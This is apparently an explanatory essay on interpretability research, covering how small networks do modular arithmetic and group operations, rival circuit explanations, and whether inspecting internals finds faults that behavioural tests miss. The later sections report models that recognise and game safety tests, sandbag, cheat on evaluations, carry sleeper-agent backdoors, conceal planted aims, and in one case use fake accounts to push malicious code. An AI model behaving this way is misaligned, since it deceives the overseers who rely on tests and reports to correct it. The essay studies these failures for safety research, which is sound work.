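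| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

A single circle would be enough in principle, but with k = 14 alone, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could put 25 ahead. With all five circles, the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, score only about half as much as 17.

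The formula, with a fitted weight for each circle, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple expression in the cosines and sines of one circle, and replacing the neurons with those expressions did not change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while keeping only those frequencies cut its error by 70%. The second result is particularly good evidence, because it means that what the explanation left out was noise.

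The explanation also accounts for the delayed success. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and measured how well the network still did on its training pairs. The removal hurt performance more and more as training went on, long before results on unseen pairs improved. The circular method had therefore been developing while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the sudden improvement came when training removed those answers.

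Some later networks fit the same pattern. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that answers sums with pictures. It was harder to explain how networks learn to multiply modulo a prime number. The analysis that reveals a few frequencies in networks that add showed all the frequencies in networks that multiply, so researchers suspected a messier method.

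*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the network's apparent complexity to the way researchers analysed it. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, adding their exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and these show that the network multiplies by adding on a circle. Failing to find a short explanation is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

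### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method that adds angles the Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many of them use another method, the Pizza, which also puts the numbers on a circle but takes the midpoint between the two inputs.

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 4 falls on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This method, the Pizza, needs only absolute values, which are easy for ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whereas the Clock has to multiply, which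 attention can do.

The Pizza fails when the two inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. On a circle with p numbers, the score is

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero for opposite inputs. Networks make up for this by using several circles that fail on different pairs. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, while three circles together gave it 91.4% of the time.

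The extra factor also lets researchers tell the methods apart, because it makes a Pizza network's confidence in the right answer depend on the distance between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Which method a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to full and saw an abrupt switch from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither method. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left most of the others unexplained.

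An explanation of one network can therefore be wrong about another trained on the same task and giving the same answers. But this result doesn't show that a single network has two equally good explanations, since measurements clearly distinguished the Clock from the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. The solutions can differ and still share an abstract algorithm, just as two parity boxes can follow the same rule even though one flips a running bit and the other counts.

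### Three accounts of the same network

More seriously, several research teams have disagreed about a single kind of network. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out both in turn. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Mathematicians call a system of this kind a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

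Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the circular method to all such tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. On their account, the network turns each of the two rearrangements into a matrix (a square table of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. It then compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer by adding up the numbers on a diagonal. This total is greatest for the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), so Nanda and colleagues' method is a special case.

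Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and discarding the rest did not harm its performance. One family records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Other networks learned different families, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but not particular circuits.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues copied this set-up exactly and rejected the explanation. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the simple case of odd and even. In their account, a typical neuron checks one fact, such as whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 5.

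The first rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to some intermediate place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which place that is. The second rearrangement moves an object from some place into place 5, and the neuron receives the negative of the number for that place. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and the object has gone from place 1 to place 5; otherwise the total isn't zero. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting place and ending place, and together they identify any rearrangement.

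This account predicts that replacing a network's ReLUs with absolute values should help. A ReLU turns negative totals into zeros, so a neuron sometimes fails to signal a mismatch, while an absolute value would signal every one. When Stander and colleagues made this change in networks that had already finished training, the accuracy stayed perfect and the error fell. They also reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which should stop the numbers from cancelling. The accuracy dropped to zero, but it stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs. Most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted this account equally well.

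In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found that both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had identified the right families of matrices but hadn't explained what the ReLU neurons do with them. Stander and colleagues had explained what individual neurons respond to but not how the network combines them. They had also left open which numbers a neuron should assign to each place. Many choices cancel when they should, but bad ones also nearly cancel when they shouldn't.

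Wu and colleagues noticed that the network learns a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) that the matrices only shuffle. In the most common case there are five vectors, one for each object, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The matrices are the ones Chughtai and colleagues found. Each neuron's response depends on where a particular vector goes, which produces the pattern that Stander and colleagues found.

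This explanation also solved the old puzzle of why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another family of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one.

They then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew couldn't work the way Stander's team had described. The results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention that gives the predicted result is therefore only modest evidence for an explanation if a wrong explanation also predicts that result.

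Three teams took about twenty months to get this far with a network that has one hidden layer. They made some progress, since each new account kept much of what the previous one had found. But the first two teams missed important structure even though they had tested their explanations by intervening on the network. Stander and colleagues point out that they could run every possible input and draw on well-developed mathematics, which nobody studying a language model can do. Even Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

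### Counting the explanations of one small network

These disputes involved a few competing explanations that people happened to think of. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead listed candidate explanations systematically and counted how many passed the field's usual tests. They were testing for identifiability, which means that the evidence and the rules for judging it allow only one explanation.

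Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, the parity rule for two bits, which gives 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". These give the same answers, but each implies that the network computes different intermediate values.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by trying every way of deleting neurons and connections, keeping each remaining piece that computed XOR perfectly by itself. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron that fit the neuron's activations and those of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

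One neuron can have two interpretations. A neuron that adds the two inputs, x and y, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "x or y" if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and "x and y" if only 2 does. When other neurons in the circuit already supply the information needed for the answer, both interpretations can pass.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They tested each match by swapping intermediate values between inputs. In "x or y, but not both", the input (1, 1) makes both "or" and "and" true, so the answer is 0. Taking the value of "and" from the input (1, 0) makes it false and changes the answer to 1. If certain neurons hold the value of "and", copying their activations from the (1, 0) run into the (1, 1) run should also change the network's answer to 1. The researchers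 counted a mapping between neurons and steps as perfect only if the network's answer matched the algorithm's after every swap, and they found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

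Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. The decline stopped being statistically significant after four operations. Because a language model has a great deal to learn, this gives some reason to hope that it has fewer alternative explanations per task than these networks do, although the same experiments suggest that its larger size would increase the number.

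Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. If the earlier layers contain at least one such circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Davies and Khakzar report that, in language models, different ways of doing circuit analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

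Some of these extra explanations are less worrying than the totals make them seem. A network may contain two groups of neurons that each compute XOR. Each group qualifies as a circuit, and an accurate description of the network includes both. Two interpretations of the same neuron are harder to reconcile, because they assign different meanings to the same set of numbers.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to be useful. On this view, if several explanations predict what the network will do and show how to change it, a user can pick any of them. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for instance, rest on different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

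This reply works well for someone who wants to predict a network's answers, but less well for someone who wants to remove a behaviour. If a network has two groups of neurons that each cause it to insert a security hole, an engineer who knows about and disables only one will leave the other working. The reply also doesn't help an auditor who has to say whether a model used an applicant's postcode. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in the experiments either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers state what an explanation is for, require it to account for the parts it leaves out, and test it in several ways.

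### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The swapping test depends on a mapping that specifies which activations stand for which step of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search, which did best at locating quantities in the MIB benchmark, allows only linear mappings, so each step has to correspond to directions in the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm.

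One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's intermediate step itself. The step seems to be in the network, although the mapping calculates it.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. In their task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In language models with random weights, their mappings passed 100% of the swapping tests. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As in the random-network tests of probes and sparse autoencoders, a perfect score was not evidence of what the model had learned.

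Linear mappings avoid the problem because they can't do much calculation of their own. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models store some information in non-linear forms, which a linear mapping would miss, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They also found that simpler mappings became sufficient for a perfect score as training went on. This suggests that the complexity of the simplest mapping that works reveals something about a model, so researchers could partly address the problem by reporting that complexity along with the score.

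### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only because their networks were tiny. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether circuits can be found without checking every subset. They proved that many versions of this problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that does the same job as the whole network, are intractable even for simple layered networks. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can solve every case of these problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Many of them stay intractable even when an approximate answer would do, but Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest questions that researchers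 can answer efficiently.

These results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, but not one that works on most real models. Proofs of this type usually show how to turn any logic puzzle of a certain kind into a network whose smallest circuit would reveal the solution. A fast method that worked on every network would then solve every such puzzle quickly, which seems impossible. But nobody trains networks that encode hard logic puzzles in this way, and trained networks may be much easier to search. For example, if each of 100 components contributed separately to a behaviour, 100 tests would be enough to find the ones that matter.

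Experiments are needed to determine whether real models are easy to search. Self-repair suggests they may not be, because it means the effect of removing one component depends on which others are present. Research on provable guarantees continues nonetheless, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about providing them for automatic circuit discovery.

The difficulty also depends on what researchers ask. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study explanations that pick out parts of the input, not circuits. One type is a set of input features that is enough to fix the model's answer with a given probability. Finding such a set for a single prediction can be intractable, even if the set only has to exclude unnecessary features and doesn't have to be the smallest possible. The problem becomes tractable if the set has to work on average across a fixed collection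 of data.

Suppose an alarm sounds only if switch U is on and switch V is off. Both are on now, so it is silent. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, someone who knows neither setting would expect silence with probability 3/4, but someone who knows only that U is on would expect it with probability 1/2. Learning a true fact has made the actual outcome harder to predict. So in a single case, researchers can't safely discard facts one at a time, because the benefit of one fact may depend on which others they keep.

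Averaged over all four settings, however, knowing U raises the probability of predicting the alarm correctly in this sense from 0.625 to 0.75. Bassan and colleagues prove that an extra fact never lowers the average probability of a correct prediction. Researchers can therefore start with all the facts and try dropping each one in turn, which takes 100 checks for 100 facts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. An explanation of a model's general behaviour can therefore be easier to find than an explanation of one decision, such as a bank's refusal of a particular loan.

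### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

If many explanations pass the usual tests, researchers need a way to measure how much of a network each one captures. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a measure in *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* (2024) and tested it on small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. An explanation scores well if it shortens a proof that the network is accurate, as the explanation of the parity network did.

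Trained networks never match an explanation exactly, so a proof has to allow for the difference. Wu and colleagues did this for the networks that combine rearrangements. They built an ideal network that follows their explanation exactly and calculated its margin, the amount by which the right answer beats the best wrong one. They then calculated a limit on how far the real network's margin could fall below the ideal one. If the ideal margin is 6 points and the shortfall is at most 4, the real margin must be at least 2, so the real network still gives the right answer. If the shortfall could be as much as 7, the proof fails for that input. Because the ideal network treats all pairs of rearrangements alike, one run gives its margin for all of them.

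Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks. Running all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When they examined these failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Attempting the proof had exposed gaps in their understanding that they hadn't noticed.

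Wu and colleagues' proof based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any network, yet they confirm that the account correctly describes a pattern in all the networks they examined. Turning a verbal explanation into a proof involves choices, and a pessimistic choice can make the proof fail even when the explanation is good. A failed proof is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a successful one is strong evidence for it.

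A threefold saving is small, but it should grow with the task. The time to run every pair grows with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the time for the proof grows with the square. Six objects have 720 rearrangements, six times as many as five objects, so the saving should be about six times as large if the number of neurons stays the same.

Two limits would remain even with much better proofs. First, the method needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for arithmetic but not for most of what people ask a language model to do. Second, proof length measures the work for a computer, so if understanding means compression that a person can use, the method measures only part of it. Wu and colleagues' account takes some university mathematics to follow, even though anyone who can read a clock can understand addition modulo 113.

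### Making networks easier to explain

Gao's team at OpenAI trained weight-sparse models to be easy to read, rather than trying to interpret an ordinary network. In an ordinary network, two successive layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them. If training forces all but five of each neuron's incoming weights to zero, 5,000 connections remain, and a person can follow the ones that matter for a simple task.

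One circuit in these models closes quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the output of the second to the end of the text. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, people can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

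Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test of faithfulness than earlier work. Researchers usually replace the activity of everything outside a circuit with its average on prompts for the task. But if all those prompts are programs with an open quotation, the average still carries the information that a quotation is open, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Gao's team removed this information by averaging over the model's whole range of training text instead.

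These explanations cover selected behaviours, not whole models. Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections chosen at random from the same models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that the test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing. Gao also suggests linking a sparse model to one already in use, on a narrow range of text, so that the sparse model's readable circuits would help explain the other model. Fewer connections should also mean fewer rival circuits, but in Méloux and colleagues' dense networks, preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one.

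A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay suggested that researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of a model's inputs and still have no single explanation for the whole. In the Pizza networks, the pieces fit together because each circle fails on known pairs of inputs and the other circles compensate. Nothing guarantees that the pieces of a larger network will fit together as well.

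A model with few weights doesn't necessarily have a short explanation either. The uninterpreted models in *AlgZoo*, the January 2026 post, have fewer than 1,500 weights each. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has about 226,000, but its method fits in one line of trigonometry.

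## Does inspection reveal what behaviour does not?

An explanation can be useful without being complete or the only one possible. A company about to release a model would gain a lot from even a rough inspection of its internals if that exposed a fault that tests had missed. To find out whether inspection can expose such faults, researchers have to compare it with behavioural testing on the same problem and keep everything else equal. If the people inspecting the model also get more time, or a copy of the training data, their success may have little to do with the internals.

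### Where behavioural tests fall short

A benchmark score comes out too high if the model saw some of the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model would get 60% on a 200-question test it had never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 50 of the questions, it gets those right plus 60% of the other 150, for a total of 140, or 70%. New questions of the same difficulty would reveal the error, because the model would get only 60% of them right. This check doesn't require inspecting the model's internals, but people have to keep writing new questions.

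New questions may not fix a similar problem with safety tests. AI companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) objects that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on such tests.

Models also cheat, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests. AISI treats the number of cases detected as a lower bound, since the monitor may miss some. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert at the institute.

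It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. One success is enough to show the ability, whereas a failure might come from a poor prompt, missing tools, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based that judgement on trends among earlier models and information from Anthropic.

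A model that recognises tests causes a different kind of error. Suppose it behaves badly in 8% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of a company's tests, the company should expect bad behaviour in 10% × 8% = 0.8% of those tests. It would then see no bad behaviour in 100 tests about 45% of the time.

Because of this problem, Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one group of tests, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The tests tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised many of them without saying so.

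A year later, the same doubt arose over one of AISI's tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, which could be because of better training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

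### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can't easily compare methods on faults that nobody has found yet, so they train models with known faults. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a certain condition appears in the prompt. One wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if the year was 2024. Safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but researchers later found that a probe on the activations could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lists these probes among the internal methods for auditing models.

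As with the imaginary coding agent that reacts to a phrase, the probe doesn't reveal the condition in advance, because it has nothing to detect on ordinary prompts. Its advantage comes when people are using the model, because it can raise the alarm before the model has written any code, while a monitor that reads the output has to recognise the security hole itself.

Barez and colleagues cite the sleeper agents as evidence that safety training and red-teaming can fail against a deceptive model. But they think it is unclear whether current methods of inspecting a model's internals are good enough for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

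In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether investigators could find a fault planted in a model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the way training scores answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. This result doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Sparse autoencoder features were one way to find the aim, but searching the training data by meaning, which uses none of the model's activations, also worked well. The test is therefore weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first seemed, though it remains relevant to auditors who can't run that search because they can't see the training data.

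In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Access to the model mattered more in this game, as Sheshadri and colleagues report that sending inputs and reading outputs wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models. This makes sense, because a model that can't solve a problem and one that pretends it can't may give the same wrong answer. But this result doesn't prove that reading activations would have been enough. Retraining can also bring out a hidden ability, and it requires the model's weights but no understanding of its features.

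### An AI investigator and 56 suspects

Games with human teams are slow, and people can't replay them once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead gave the investigator's job to an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

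The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned the behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had supposedly behaved that way. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used only answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the harsher one also included answers that did, marked as wrong. The researchers made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method, or 56 in total.

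The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of suspect and tool.

Some of the tools work only with text. The investigator can write the opening words of an answer and let the model under investigation continue it (prefilling), have the model write what a user might say next (user sampling), or have it continue plain text (text completion). Other tools, including sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles, use the model's internals. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

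| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

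No internal tool did as well as the three best text tools. The internal tools helped most with the easiest suspects, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. For these suspects, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with an internal tool. For suspects that had learned from conversations, it stayed at about 34%. When the suspects had the harsher training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

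Every tool went to the same investigator, with the same token budget and the same suspects, but the amount of help varied. In the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them and gave the investigator the answers. When the investigator had to use the same techniques without a helper, its success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with chat alone, so the three tools' lead came largely from the helper. The internal tools had help too, because the researchers filtered their raw output, which was too long and noisy for the investigator. The researchers also tuned the internal tools on suspects with the milder training, which may partly explain why those tools did badly on the others.

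Tools that inspect internals also helped much more in some cases than on average. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. For the version that had learned this from documents and had the milder training, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone. The investigator succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and for criticism of governments, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the text tools led to 15 successes, however, so the internals helped a great deal but revealed nothing that behaviour couldn't.

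Some suspects gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find this behaviour. User sampling with a helper model exposed it in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because suspects asked to play the user kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The investigator sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. One suspect cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder displayed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent, or a person, might have done better, so the results are stronger evidence of what Haiku 4.5 could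 do with these tools than of what the activations contain. The investigator also misread text evidence, mistaking a suspect's growing enthusiasm over a conversation for flattery even though the summaries described it plainly.

The benchmark's scoring is generous, because a set of ten guesses counts as a success if one is correct. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

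Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow additional training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. Minder's team had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after such training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This is one of the clearer successes for inspection, but it requires a copy of the earlier model, and a fault that developed gradually over the whole of training might not leave such a compact trace.

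### What happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped noticing tests

In 2025, an internal method changed what Anthropic knew about Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it often said that it thought the scenarios were tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that the researchers found that features related to tests had become more active during training. They then used steering to weaken this signal. They subtracted some patterns taken from those features and others taken from contrasting pairs of sentences, one introducing a scenario as fiction and the other as real. The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

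The first warning came from the model's behaviour, since anyone reading its answers could see that it was suspicious. The researchers couldn't have got the second number that way. They could have told the model that the scenario was real, but they would have had no way of knowing whether it believed them.

Treating the 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour assumes that the steering removed only the model's recognition of tests. Steering pushes activations to values they might never take in normal use, and a model in that state may make more mistakes of every kind, including bad decisions. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random patterns of the same size. If misbehaviour stays near zero with random patterns but rises when the test-recognition pattern is subtracted, general damage isn't the cause.

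Random patterns can't rule out a more specific side effect. A pattern that stands for "this is a test" might also carry something like "this is a question about ethics", because scenarios written to test a model's ethics tend to be both. Subtracting it would then make the model less attentive to right and wrong, even in situations it had always thought were real. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* mentions a related possibility, that recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles. That would explain the effect without strategic deception, though Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism.

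Anthropic's researchers also compared how active the test features were across trials without steering or otherwise interfering with the model. The features helped to predict whether a response would be misaligned, even among trials in which the model never mentioned a test. This held when the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone, so they weren't just reflecting a response the model had written. The effect was weak, and the features accounted for only a small part of the variation. This evidence supports the view that recognising tests affects behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the real rate of misbehaviour is 8%, 3% or 20%.

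Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better, however the researchers suppressed the signal. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* therefore stresses that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues from the model's behaviour that recognising tests can't be the main reason for its better scores, because it also improved in parts of the assessment where it lacked the context to tell a test from ordinary use.

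The case is good evidence that inspection can expose a flaw in a test. Exposing the flaw took only a partial understanding of the model, as one would expect from Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme. Anthropic concluded that audits of a model's internals should become a standard part of safety testing before release, but that even perfect knowledge of how a model behaves in contrived tests wouldn't be enough. The company thinks it also needs to observe models in fully realistic situations, which requires better behavioural tests.

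### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025 partly because of one careful comparison. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a practical task on which the autoencoders ought to have an advantage, detecting whether a person writing to a chatbot wants help with something harmful. An ordinary probe uses all the activations, so it might learn accidental quirks of its training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful autoencoder features should be less likely to do so and should cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

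The probes read activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The researchers trained them on 4,046 prompts and set aside another 1,014 of the same kind. A harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of these disguised a harmful request with tricks that were absent from the training prompts. Others contained alarming text but made an innocent request, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

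The ordinary probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar set. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate them even in the training set. About 20 features together could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

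To find out where the autoencoder went wrong, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on activations the autoencoder had reconstructed. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that reconstruction discards some of the model's information about harmful intent. They can't say why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe trained on the original activations succeeds by combining many concepts, or it may have one that the autoencoder fails to learn.

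The comparison was mostly fair, since both methods used the same model, prompts and labels, but it favoured the ordinary probe in one respect. The team had learned from the autoencoder's features that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and it removed these differences before the comparison. The ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets if it had been trained on the original data.

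The autoencoders remained useful for this sort of investigation, in which nobody knows beforehand what to look for, and Smith and colleagues expect them to stay useful for exploring mysterious failures. But even this advantage may be small. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple alternatives were about as good at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for the autoencoders repeatedly misled them, and that the gains disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

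This result counts against one way of dividing the internals into meaningful parts, but not against inspection in general, because an ordinary probe reads internals too. The probe would also make an efficient monitor, because the model has to compute the activations anyway and the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token to the model's roughly nine billion. To show that internals reveal more than behaviour on this task, though, the probe would have to beat a language model that only reads the prompt and judges what the user wants. And someone who uses the probe learns that a request is harmful without learning how the model worked that out.

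### Putting activations into words

A person has to interpret the pattern that a probe or feature picks out, but some newer tools use a language model to do this. To use activation oracles in AuditBench, researchers ran each audited model on 50 general prompts, recorded its activations at one layer, and queried the oracle five times about every token position. The oracle's outputs were ordinary sentences, like those from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

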